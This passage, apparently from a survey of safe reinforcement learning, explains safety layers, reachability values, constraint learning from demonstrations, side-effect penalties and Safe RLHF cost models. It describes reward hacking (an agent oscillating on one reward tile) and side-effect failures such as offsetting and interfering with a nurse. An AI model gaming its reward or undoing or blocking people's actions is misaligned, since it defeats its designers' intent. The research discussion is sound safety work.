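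The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of g. If the true sensitivity is 0.4, a speed of 1.0 leads to a cost of 0.9. The formula can also give a speed the robot cannot reach in time. With a current cost of 0.9, it gives a speed of about −0.33, so the robot would have to be reversing by the next step. Dalal and colleagues restrict their claim to physical systems in which an action can correct the problem within a step or a few steps, and they set the bound so that corrections start early, to allow for momentum. They also assume that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time.

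In their four simulated tasks, either a ball had to stay inside a box or a spaceship had to avoid walls. For each task, they first fitted the cost model to 1,000 episodes of random actions. They then trained a standard learning algorithm with the safety layer, ten times per task, and ran an evaluation episode after every training episode. None of the evaluation episodes violated the constraint.

They also trained the same algorithm with a penalty near the boundary instead of the safety layer, trying six widths for the penalised margin. Every width led to many violations, and the best width differed from task to task. The safety layer also sped up learning, because the spaceship no longer had to start again after hitting a wall. When the random episodes repeated one action throughout, the cost model predicted its data better but the safety layer worked less well, apparently because the data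 covered fewer situations.

### The worst future cost

The safety layer looks one step ahead, but a robot may need several steps to stop. An ordinary cost critic looks further, but it adds costs together, so it can't show whether any single step will exceed a bound. A reachability value instead records the worst cost still to come. Without discounting, the two Bellman equations, which relate a state's value to the value of the next state s′, are

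V_sum(s) = c(s) + V_sum(s′)

V_worst(s) = max( c(s), V_worst(s′) )

Suppose the robot passes a patient in four steps, with the closeness costs below. Both values follow from working backwards from the last step.

| Step | Cost | Sum from here on | Worst from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

We can tell at the start from the worst value of 0.7, but not from the sum of 1.5, that no step exceeds the bound of 0.8. Ten more steps at 0.1 would raise the sum to 2.5 without changing the worst value, while a trip with only one step, at 0.9, would have a smaller sum and break the bound.

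If the robot can choose its actions, the value of a state is the highest cost it will incur from then on if it acts to keep that maximum as low as possible. When the robot is moving at full speed just behind a patient, the present cost may be only 0.5, but the value is 1 if even the hardest braking ends in contact. Enforcing a per-step cost limit requires this kind of prediction.

Repeated updates with the undiscounted equation may not converge to a single answer. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses a discounted version introduced by Fisac and colleagues in 2019. Written for costs, it is

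V(s) = (1 − γ) · c(s) + γ · max( c(s), V(s′) )

Discounting again makes later danger count for less. With γ = 0.99 and no earlier cost, a collision 23 steps ahead has a value of 0.79, which is within the bound. When the next state is random, V(s′) is an expected value, so the equation also averages over possible outcomes. If an action has a 1 in 100 chance of a collision on the next step and no other danger, its value is about 0.01, however badly the collision would hurt the person hit.

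### Capping reward by safety

The same paper criticises filters that switch at the edge of the safe region, because a task policy that keeps pushing towards the edge causes jerky interventions, much like the shuttling that Wang and colleagues observed. It combines reward and safety in one value function instead. It measures safety by a margin that is positive when the agent is safe, so the worst future margin is a minimum. Leaving out the terms for discounting, the value of an action is

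Q(s, a) = min( r + V(s′), worst future safety margin )

Suppose hurrying past a patient is expected to earn 80 points but has a worst margin of −1, while waiting is expected to earn 60 points and has a worst margin of 100. Each action's value is the smaller of its two numbers, which gives −1 for hurrying and 60 for waiting, so the robot waits. As with a cost limit, a larger reward for hurrying wouldn't change the robot's choice.

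The cap can also hide differences between safe actions. If their margins were only 10, two safe actions predicted to earn 60 and 40 points would both be capped at 10. The paper multiplies the margin by a large factor K to prevent this. For γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 per step and a smallest margin of 0.1, its formula requires K to be about 1,010. Such large factors can make training numerically unstable, so in practice the designer has to tune K.

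In theory, the method converges to a policy that stays safe at all times and earns the highest return any such policy can. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and assumes that the safety value is clearly negative for any action that could lead out of the safe region. An action that only rarely leads out may not meet that assumption, and the guarantee doesn't hold for the neural networks used in the experiments.

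After training, the unified method had an average cost of at most 0.03 per episode in each of 11 simulated environments, even with an adversary disturbing the robot. A switching filter was often just as safe but usually earned less. On a hopping robot, the filter had no violations and a return of about 1,170, while the unified method had a cost of 0.03 and a return of about 3,267. These results are good evidence for learning the task and its safety together, but they are little evidence about accidents during training, when the safety value is still being learned.

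### Learning about harm before it happens

The main objection to all these methods is that a risk estimate learned from experience needs examples of harm before it can prevent any. Dalal and colleagues point out that a penalty has the same weakness, because it works only after enough violations have occurred for its effect to spread through the value estimates.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) accept that early violations are inevitable in an unknown environment and try to learn more from each one. An action that turned out well may lead to harm another time, so they avoid labelling any action as safe. Their classifier compares state-action pairs from runs that ended badly with pairs from all runs. If its output is F, Bayes' theorem gives the risk as F/(1 − F), so an output of 0.2 means a risk of 0.25.

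During training, the method stops a run when this risk passes a threshold and subtracts a multiple of the risk from the reward. A higher threshold allows longer exploration and more violations. On four simulated robots, the method did about as well as a leading method that learns a model of the environment, and better than others that don't learn one. It reduces the number of accidents needed for learning but does not eliminate them.

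Prior data can supply the examples of violations instead. Recovery RL starts from recorded violations, which may come from demonstrations under human supervision or from the robot's earlier tasks. The safety layer starts from 1,000 random episodes per task, each of which ended early if the agent broke the constraint. A count of zero violations during later training excludes any violations in this earlier data.

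Whether that matters depends on what a recorded violation involves. Dalal and colleagues have in mind a data centre where a conservative temperature cap triggers a backup controller before anything overheats, so the records contain breaches of the cap but no damaged machines. A hospital could similarly let its robot run into padded dummies or train it in a simulator. This works well for dangers that the dummies or the simulator reproduce, but neither would include a patient who falls while dodging the robot.

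### Pessimism and an emergency stop

Another reply is to treat an action as unsafe until there is evidence that it isn't. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called MASE. For each action, it needs an estimated cost μ and an error bound Γ, such that with high probability the true cost lies within Γ of μ everywhere. If b is the largest cost allowed on the current step, the agent may take only actions with

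min(1, μ + Γ) ≤ b

The 1 appears because no step can cost more than 1. Suppose b is 0.4 and an action has an estimated cost of 0.1. With an error bound of 0.5, the agent can't take the action because its cost could be as high as 0.6. Once more data reduces the error bound to 0.2, the cost is at most 0.3, so the agent can take it.

If no action passes the test, the agent makes an emergency stop and returns to the start. The action that led there gets a negative reward, so the agent can learn from a stop instead of an accident. The reward is −k/Γ, where k is a constant and Γ is the smallest error bound among the available actions. With k = 1, the penalty is 2 points when Γ is 0.5 and 20 points when it is 0.05. Early stops should carry smaller penalties because they are often unnecessary while the estimates are still poor. MASE also recalculates old penalties as its estimates improve.

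If the error bounds are correct, MASE keeps the cost of every step within its limit with high probability, including during training. Wachi and colleagues say that finding such bounds is very hard in general. Their practical version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the cost of an untried action from the costs of similar ones and is less certain when they are less similar. This works if costs rise gradually as the agent approaches danger, but a cost that stays at zero until contact provides no warning.

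In two Safety Gym tasks, MASE stayed within its limit in every episode, while CPO and a multiplier method repeatedly exceeded it and Sauté RL sometimes did. MASE's final policy earned less reward than those of the other methods, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to cautious error bounds that cut exploration short.

But the limit was a total cost of 20 per episode, and b was the amount remaining. The rule allows every action while b is at least 1, so without discounting, the robot could take 20 unsafe steps in an episode before MASE blocked anything. The test shows that MASE can keep total cost within a limit, but not that it can prevent a first accident. The paper also reports no violations in a grid world with a limit on every step, which is closer to a test of preventing a first accident.

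The guarantee also depends on a stop that works from any state. A robot moving slowly along a corridor nearly meets this condition if a nurse can wheel it back to the pharmacy. At full speed, the robot may hit someone while stopping, so the bound has to trigger the stop early enough to prevent a collision. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that stops requiring human help can be expensive, particularly in hazardous places, and suggest that the agent could learn to return by itself.

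### Staying safe in every plausible model

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to whole policies. Their method, SBSRL, learns how the environment responds to actions, and keeps many models that are consistent with what the agent knows so far. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted return that meets a slightly tightened cost limit in every model:

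J_C(π, model m) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M

Suppose the hospital allows 0.001 collisions per trip, and three models of how patients move predict 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0015 for the same policy. The average, 0.0006, is within the limit, but the third prediction exceeds it, which is enough to exclude the policy. The robot needs more data on how patients move before it can use that policy.

A robot that followed only policies known to be safe might never collect this data. SBSRL therefore also requires each policy to visit situations where the model's predictions are uncertain, with the total uncertainty reaching at least a set amount. If the policy with the best predicted return already does this, the requirement has no effect. When no safe policy can meet it, little useful uncertainty remains and exploration ends.

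The safety margin Δ covers the difference between reality and the closest of the M models. The number of models needed to have one that close, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp( −n(B²/2 + φ) ) )

Here n is the number of state variables, B bounds how far the real environment departs from the initial model, and φ grows as the required match becomes closer. For δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 1, the guarantee requires 59 models for one state variable and about 490,000 for four. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

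In two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within its cost limit throughout training, while a version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it in both. The researchers then trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres, using a small set of neural networks in place of the theoretical models. The cost was the energy lost in collisions. Over three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed safe, while a version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs during training.

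The car began with a dataset of real drives, so it didn't have to learn from scratch that tyres were dangerous. More generally, Vignola and colleagues state that no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge. Their theory assumes a known bound on the initial model's errors and at least one policy that is safe in every environment within that bound. Even then, the guarantee covers only the expected cost of each episode, not the cost of every step.

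## Costs that are not written by hand

A safety layer or a recovery policy can only prevent harm that the cost function measures. The hospital's function left out the patient who falls while dodging the robot because its designer had not thought of her. Some researchers therefore get the cost from recordings of people who already do the job safely, or from people who watch the robot and mark its bad runs. A language model can also write the function as code, and a general measure of change can replace the list of dangers.

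### What a detour reveals

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover unwritten rules from recorded behavior, assuming the reward is known. For example, the recordings might show nurses pushing medicine trolleys from the pharmacy to the ward. The method searches for routes that would have earned more reward than the ones the nurses chose. If the nurses repeatedly pass up a faster route, it infers that something on that route is forbidden.

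Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a probability. They assume that people usually, but not always, prefer routes with more reward. If C is the set of forbidden states and actions, a route ξ with total reward R(ξ) has the probability

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if ξ avoids C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the routes that C allows. Forbidding a route that nobody took makes Z(C) smaller and the recorded routes more probable. The best C therefore removes as much probability as possible without forbidding any recorded route.

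In a small example grid, three parallel corridors are each four squares long. The pharmacy and the ward are at the two ends of the lower corridor, with squares X and Y between them. The nurse loses one point per move. The direct route takes three moves, but the nurse goes up to the middle corridor, along it and down again at the far end, which takes five. Seven routes, the direct one and six detours, take at most five moves without visiting a square twice.

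| Forbidden | Routes left | Probability of the nurse's route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7.5% |
| X | 2 | 50% |
| Y | 2 | 50% |
| X and Y | 1 | 100% |
| X, Y and the whole upper corridor | 1 | 100% |

The last two rows fit the nurse's behaviour equally well. More recordings of the same trip can't show which is right, because no route of five moves reaches the upper corridor and comes back. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed for this reason. At the extreme, forbidding everything the nurses never did also fits the recordings perfectly, but the robot can then only repeat their trips.

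Scobee and Sastry avoid that extreme with a greedy algorithm. It forbids the single state, action or feature that removes the most probability, and repeats this until the fit improves by less than a threshold. They measure the fit by the KL divergence between the recorded routes and the predicted ones. In the grid, this falls from 2.59 to 0.69 when the algorithm forbids X, and to zero when it also forbids Y. Forbidding the upper corridor would not improve the fit, so the algorithm leaves it open. This keeps the explanation short, but it doesn't show that the upper corridor is safe. If the hospital later sends the robot to a room on that corridor, past an isolation ward that nurses with trolleys have to avoid, the learned cost will be zero for the whole route.

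In a simulated grid of 9 by 9 squares, the algorithm recovered most of the true constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on one diagonal move that demonstrators would rarely have made even without the ban. Scobee and Sastry then learned a reward from people crossing an empty space, and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor of the same space. The algorithm marked only some of the obstacle's squares, and also marked three squares outside it. With a lower threshold, it would have found more of the obstacle but probably produced more false alarms.

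Chou and colleagues had already examined which dangers demonstrations can reveal, in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018). Their method can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within one time step of a state known to be safe, so it can map the outer layer of an obstacle but not the interior. What it can learn also depends on what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. A nurse's detour is a strong clue that the shorter route is unsafe if she was hurrying, but not if she didn't care about distance, because she then had no reason to prefer the shorter route.

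The method also assumes that the reward is correct. If the nurses use the middle corridor because the coffee machine is there, the assumed reward is wrong, and the algorithm will wrongly mark X and Y as dangerous. Every recording must also obey the rule. If one nurse cuts through X on one trip in a thousand, the algorithm will never forbid X. Scobee and Sastry list this requirement among those they hoped to relax.

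### A cost network learned from experts

A corridor with continuous positions and speeds has too many states to test one by one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of forbidden states with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output is close to 1 if an action is allowed and close to 0 if it is forbidden. The cost is 1 − ζ(s, a).

Training alternates between two stages. First, an ordinary constrained algorithm with a multiplier trains a policy to maximise the reward while keeping the current cost very low. Then the network compares the policy's runs with the experts' and moves its parameters in the direction

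average of ∇ log ζ over expert runs − average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's runs

This raises ζ for what the experts do and lowers it for what only the policy does. Where both behave alike, the two terms cancel. An extra term pushes ζ towards 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible. In the grid, the first policy would go straight through X and Y, the network would assign them a cost, and the next policy would have to take another route.

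In one test of reward hacking, an agent was supposed to drive laps around a track but got 3 points whenever it drove onto a marked tile, so it learned to move back and forth on one tile. With a constraint learned from an expert that drove proper laps, it performed as well as the expert. The method also reached expert level with two simulated running robots that could run backwards more easily than forwards but were not allowed to cross a certain line.

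A simpler variant, which added log ζ to the reward, did equally well in these tests. It did worse when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraint learned with a four-legged robot to a moving point with a different task and to a copy of the robot with two disabled legs. Both reached expert level only with the full method's constraint. With the simpler variant's constraint, they committed no violations but earned less than an agent that ignored the constraint, apparently because the learned constraint forbade too much. The true constraint was a fixed line on the ground, which is about the easiest kind to transfer.

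Liu and colleagues point out that when the task reward changes, a learned penalty may be too small, but a learned ban still holds, as a limit set by hand does.

### The point of no return

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that a constraint learned from careful drivers identifies the states from which hitting a tree is inevitable, not just the locations of the trees. Control engineers call this set of states the backward reachable tube. A careful driver never enters it, so her recordings look the same whether she is avoiding only the trees or every state that leads inevitably to one.

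Learning a constraint from demonstrations can help because the constraint already includes the braking distance, which a cost for contact alone leaves out. The 2025 paper *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses such a constraint to train a neural network that marks the region in which a controller can keep a system safe.

A constraint learned from demonstrations depends on the demonstrator's braking distance. Suppose a nurse's trolley at full speed needs one metre to stop, so the learned constraint forbids full speed within one metre of a person. A heavier robot needs two metres. At a distance of 1.5 metres, the constraint still allows it to travel at full speed, although it can no longer avoid a collision. A light robot that can stop within half a metre slows down sooner than it needs to. Qadri and colleagues conclude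 that we shouldn't expect a learned constraint to transfer between machines with different dynamics unless it is adjusted. Their proof covers one task and assumes exact optimisation. With limited recordings, the learned region can be wrong even for the original machine.

Some rules depend on the order of events, such as a rule that a nurse may enter the isolation ward only after washing her hands. A cost on single states and actions cannot express such a rule unless the state includes the relevant history. *ILCL* (2025) learns these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "A before B". It evaluates each learned rule by training new policies with it in new, randomly generated environments, which is a better test than reusing the original map.

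*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses excessive caution. The Q-values in its algorithm, SafeQIL, combine expected reward with an assessment of each state's safety. The algorithm accepts some possibly unsafe steps if they make highly rewarded behaviour much more likely. This may be sensible when a constraint forbids too much, but it gives up the strict separation that made a ban independent of the reward.

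### Labels on whole runs

People can often recognise unsafe behaviour more easily than they can demonstrate safe behaviour, particularly for a machine whose body is unlike theirs. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask an evaluator to watch recorded runs and label each run, or each segment of it, as safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. They assume that the cost is binary and that the designer already knows the cost limit.

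The program has to work out which step was to blame. If p(s, a) is the estimated probability that a step is safe, a whole segment is safe with probability

p(s₁, a₁) · p(s₂, a₂) · … · p(s_k, a_k)

This product becomes very small over a long segment. It is about 0.007 when p = 0.99 at each of 500 steps, and training on such small numbers is unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step is the share of that step's appearances that were in safe segments. The learned cost is 1 if this share is below one half.

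Suppose the hospital labels whole trips, and the robot passes the linen room on 40 of them. On 30 of those trips, it later enters the forbidden zone by the operating theatre. Passing the linen room is harmless, but only 10 of those 40 trips are safe, so its learned cost is 1. If the evaluator labels ten-second segments instead, the linen room and the zone will mostly fall in different segments and the error disappears, but the evaluator has more work to do.

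Errors of this kind can only make the learned cost too high. An unsafe step always makes its segment unsafe, so the classifier never labels it safe. A policy that meets the limit on the learned cost therefore meets the real limit too. This holds only if the evaluator misses nothing and the labelled runs include every state. If an evaluator overlooks a brush against a drip stand in six segments out of ten, and nothing else in those segments is unsafe, the classifier learns to assign that contact zero cost.

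The second condition fails whenever training produces a policy that visits new states. Chirra and colleagues ask for labels whenever a run contains enough states that the evaluator has not seen, and stop once the runs become familiar. This keeps the cost up to date with the policy, but the evaluator can label objectionable behavior only after the robot has done it. In simulated navigation and driving, they report results close to those of training with the true cost. They also report that a learned cost could be used to train a robot with a different body from scratch without further labels.

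Later work relaxes other parts of this setup. *TraCeS* (2025) also starts from labels on whole runs, and learns how much each step contributed to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns from people's preferences and treats both the cost and the limit as unknown. Language model developers similarly use human judgements to score harmful text.

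### Cost functions written by a language model

A language model can turn a description of the danger into a program that calculates the cost. In 2024, Wang, Ma and colleagues claimed in *E2CFD* to be the first to do this for safe reinforcement learning. Their prompt describes the task and the safety requirement, and includes the original reward and cost code. The model writes several candidate cost functions, and engineers add a few imperfect ones of their own. A compiler rejects functions with syntax errors, and a person rejects any that plainly contradict the safety requirement.

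The program then briefly trains an agent with each candidate and scores the result using a function that the language model also generated. It gives the model a weighted sum of the candidates, with better ones counting for more, as the starting point for the next round. Training adds the finished function to the reward as a penalty, without enforcing a limit.

The test was a Safety Gym task in which a simulated point robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards. The table compares ordinary PPO, which had no cost signal, with four versions of E2CFD. Two used one generated scoring function (A) and two used another (B). The "early" versions scored each candidate after a short stretch of training, and the "late" versions after a longer stretch.

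| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that touched a hazard | Training time relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 22.0% | 1.00 |
| E2CFD, A, late | 100% | 0.0% | 1.60 |
| E2CFD, A, early | 100% | 2.3% | 1.08 |
| E2CFD, B, late | 86.7% | 1.3% | 1.79 |
| E2CFD, B, early | 100% | 3.9% | 1.11 |

All four versions greatly reduced contact with hazards, and early scoring saved most of the extra time. With late scoring, more than one in eight runs went unfinished under function B, while all runs finished under function A. An error in how a language model interprets the safety requirement may appear in both the cost and the score meant to expose it.

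The hazards stayed in the same places throughout, and each method had only three training runs. The rounds of scoring could therefore have favoured a cost function that suits this one map. Standard algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also met a cost limit of 10 in this task, although E2CFD's costs were lower.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses the language model more narrowly. Given descriptions of the danger and the robot's observations, the model writes a function that returns 1 if an observation is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The method is for learning from recorded runs that contain few violations, so the prompt also includes an instruction to treat situations close to a violation as unsafe. This adds warnings that are missing from the recorded runs, but the designer has to adjust the cost limit, as with any cost that includes near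 misses.

Generated code has an advantage over a cost network when the policy changes. A rule such as "unsafe if the distance to a person is below half a metre" means the same thing in a corridor that no recording covers, and an engineer can read it before the robot moves. However, the language model can use only what the prompt describes. If the observations don't include whether anybody has fallen, revising the code can't produce a cost for frightening patients into falling. The language model might well suggest this danger if asked to list what could go wrong, but somebody would then have to add a sensor to detect it.

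### Penalising change itself

Side-effect measures penalise the difference between the state of the world and a baseline, often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so nobody has to specify each danger. The usual example is a vase that a robot knocks over on its shortest route because the reward doesn't account for it.

Krakovna and colleagues define the difference by what the agent can still reach. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), the reachability of a state x from a state s is

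R(s; x) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps that the agent needs to get from s to x. With γ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever getting there. If s′ is the baseline state, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

penalty = (1/|S|) · Σ over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose the robot can stand in ten positions and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes 20 states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 20. Once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer reach the ten states with a whole vase, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. Driving to another position has no penalty, because the robot can drive back.

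Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, needs no list of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards R₁ to R_N, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could still earn from it after taking action a. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the method, it compares these values with those after a baseline action a₀, such as standing still. With the usual scaling, the agent then maximises

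r(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)| / Σ Q_i(s, a₀)

λ is a weight the designer fixes beforehand. Suppose one auxiliary reward is for standing at the window and another is for putting flowers in the vase, and each is worth 10 if the robot stands still. Knocking over the vase leaves the first at 10 and reduces the second to 0, so the change is 10/20 = 0.5. If the robot loses one extra point by going round the vase, and doing so changes neither value, it goes round only when λ is above 2.

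AUP also penalises gains. If the robot picks up a master key that raises both values from 10 to 13, the change is 6/20 = 0.3, even though nothing has broken. Relative reachability would ignore the key because it counts only losses. Penalising gains makes the agent less likely to collect powers it doesn't need, but it also discourages useful ones. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares Q-values in a similar way but penalises only decreases.

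### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can create new misbehaviour. Suppose the robot is rewarded for lifting the vase off a moving belt before it falls off the end.

One possible baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had never acted. In that world the vase is broken. After the rescue, the states with a broken vase are several steps away. With γ below 1, this makes them harder to reach than in the baseline, so the robot receives a small penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. It can collect its reward, then put the vase back on the belt and let it smash, which makes the world match the baseline again. Researchers call this offsetting.

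Another baseline is the world as it was at the start. This removes the reason to smash the vase, but it also penalizes the robot for changes that people make. If a nurse throws away wilted flowers, the starting state can no longer be reached, so the robot has a reason to stop her, which is called interference.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which *Considerate Self-imagination* also uses, compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so standing still is never penalized and each effect is penalized only once. If a robot has taken a vase off a conveyor belt that would have broken it, doing nothing would now leave the vase whole, so putting it back counts as harm. The comparison has to include later effects, because the vase is still whole when the robot sets it down. A weakness of this baseline is that a robot that opens a fire door to get through has no reason to close it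 again, because the next step's baseline already includes the open door.

### From vases to SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test in environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and a small disturbance can spread. It called side effects "a large and unsolved problem" and said that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments. Relative reachability has to consider every state, which is impractical because even a 25 by 25 grid of cells, each alive or dead, has more than 10¹⁸⁸ possible patterns.

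Turner and colleagues later applied AUP to SafeLife, using a single, randomly generated auxiliary reward. This work became a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The agent avoided many side effects and still completed its task, with a modest loss in performance. This is encouraging because nobody had to tell the agent which patterns mattered, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that the agent will avoid a particular side effect.

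λ is still hard to set, as with any fixed penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts it during use. A designer could also treat the measured change as a cost with its own limit, though a hospital manager would find an average change of 0.5 in attainable utility much harder to judge than a collision rate. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, who learn a penalty for side effects from feedback and limit the loss in task performance instead of the side effects. Their agent reduces side effects as far as it can within that limit. The hospital would state how much delay it accepts, and that would determine the amount of harm.

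*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* also points out that AUP and a related method protect the agent's own options. If the robot parks a heavy cart across a patient's door, the patient can't get out, but the robot's own options hardly change because it can move the cart away whenever it likes. Conversely, when a patient swallows the medicine that the robot delivered, nobody can undo it, even though this was the purpose of the trip. These measures respond to irreversibility from the agent's point of view, which only sometimes coincides with harm.

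These costs also rely on values Q_i estimated from experience, which may not suit a new policy. An agent that reaches unfamiliar places may misjudge what it could still achieve there. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If the robot is rolling at full speed towards a patient and doing nothing means not braking, the collision is part of the baseline and has no penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a reference point that would fit this case better, the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy proposed it in 2021 as a standard for performance, not for side effects, and in the corridor it would require a nurse close enough to take over in time.

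## Harm costs in training language models

Researchers can train a language model with a cost signal, where the unsafe event is a harmful answer, such as a guide to committing a crime. No written rule picks out every harmful answer, so the cost has to come from people's judgements.

### Learning from human preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, and then to imitate examples of good answers. Many add a third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request, or prompt, and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer y a score R such that

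P(people prefer y to y′) = σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to score higher. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes with the last token. A penalty on the KL divergence from the model's earlier version stops the model from producing odd text that happens to score well.

A single preference between two answers combines judgments of how helpful and how harmful each one is. Suppose somebody asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is a clear, well-organised guide, and the other refuses and mentions the law. Anyone picking the better answer must weigh harm against helpfulness, and people weigh them differently.

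### Two judgements of every answer

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked the two questions separately. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to child abuse, and labelled it safe if it posed no risk in any category and harmful otherwise. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the example, the guide ranks first for helpfulness, the refusal ranks first for harmlessness, and only the guide is labelled harmful.

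The labelling scheme came from the *BeaverTails* dataset (2023), in which helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with safety labels. A model trained on helpfulness alone would therefore learn almost nothing about harm, so harm has to be judged separately.

Separate questions also made the annotators somewhat more consistent. They agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference. But they still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgements, which limits the precision of any cost learned from those judgements.

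### A cost with a meaningful zero

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the labels together. If y₁ is the more harmful answer of a pair and y₂ the less harmful one, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(y₂))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is small when the more harmful answer has the higher cost. The other two are small when harmful answers have positive costs and safe answers have negative ones. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and harmful, whose cost is zero.

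Suppose the model gives the guide a cost of 2 and the refusal a cost of −1. The ranking term is then about 0.05, and the whole loss is about 0.49. If the model adds 5 to both costs, the ranking term stays the same because it depends only on the difference. But the refusal now has a cost of 4, which contradicts its label, and the loss rises to about 4.07. Rankings alone can't determine where zero lies, so a cost limit based only on them has no clear meaning.

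### The limit and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this too hard to enforce for every possible answer to every prompt, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(y)] subject to E[C(y)] ≤ d

They solve this with PPO and a multiplier, as PPO-Lagrangian does, but the multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − d)

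This keeps λ positive without a cut-off at zero, but it also makes λ slow to react when it is small. If α = 0.04 and the average cost (a moving average of the cost model's recent outputs) is 2 above the limit, one update raises λ by about 8 per cent when λ is 1, but by only 0.8 per cent when λ is 0.1. A model that has met its limit for a long time can therefore become more harmful for a while before the penalty recovers.

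### Three rounds of training in 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that answered roughly half of their test prompts harmfully. They trained it in three rounds, collecting new answers and labels and training new reward and cost models each time. From the second round, they also wrote prompts to provoke harmful answers from the current model and added the prompts that worked to the training set. The limit d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

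The share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent. People also compared the final model's answers with the original's, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. The final model scored 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons. Comparisons by GPT-4 gave similar gains.

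These are large improvements, but Alpaca-7B was easy to improve, and Dai and colleagues wrote the test prompts themselves or took them from the same kinds of source as the training prompts. The cost model also gave the wrong sign to about one test answer in seven in the last two rounds.

### Separate labels, fixed weights and refusals

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the separation itself helped. In one comparison, they used ordinary RLHF to train a model on annotators' single overall preference for each pair of first-round answers. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This result supports combining separate labels with a limit, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

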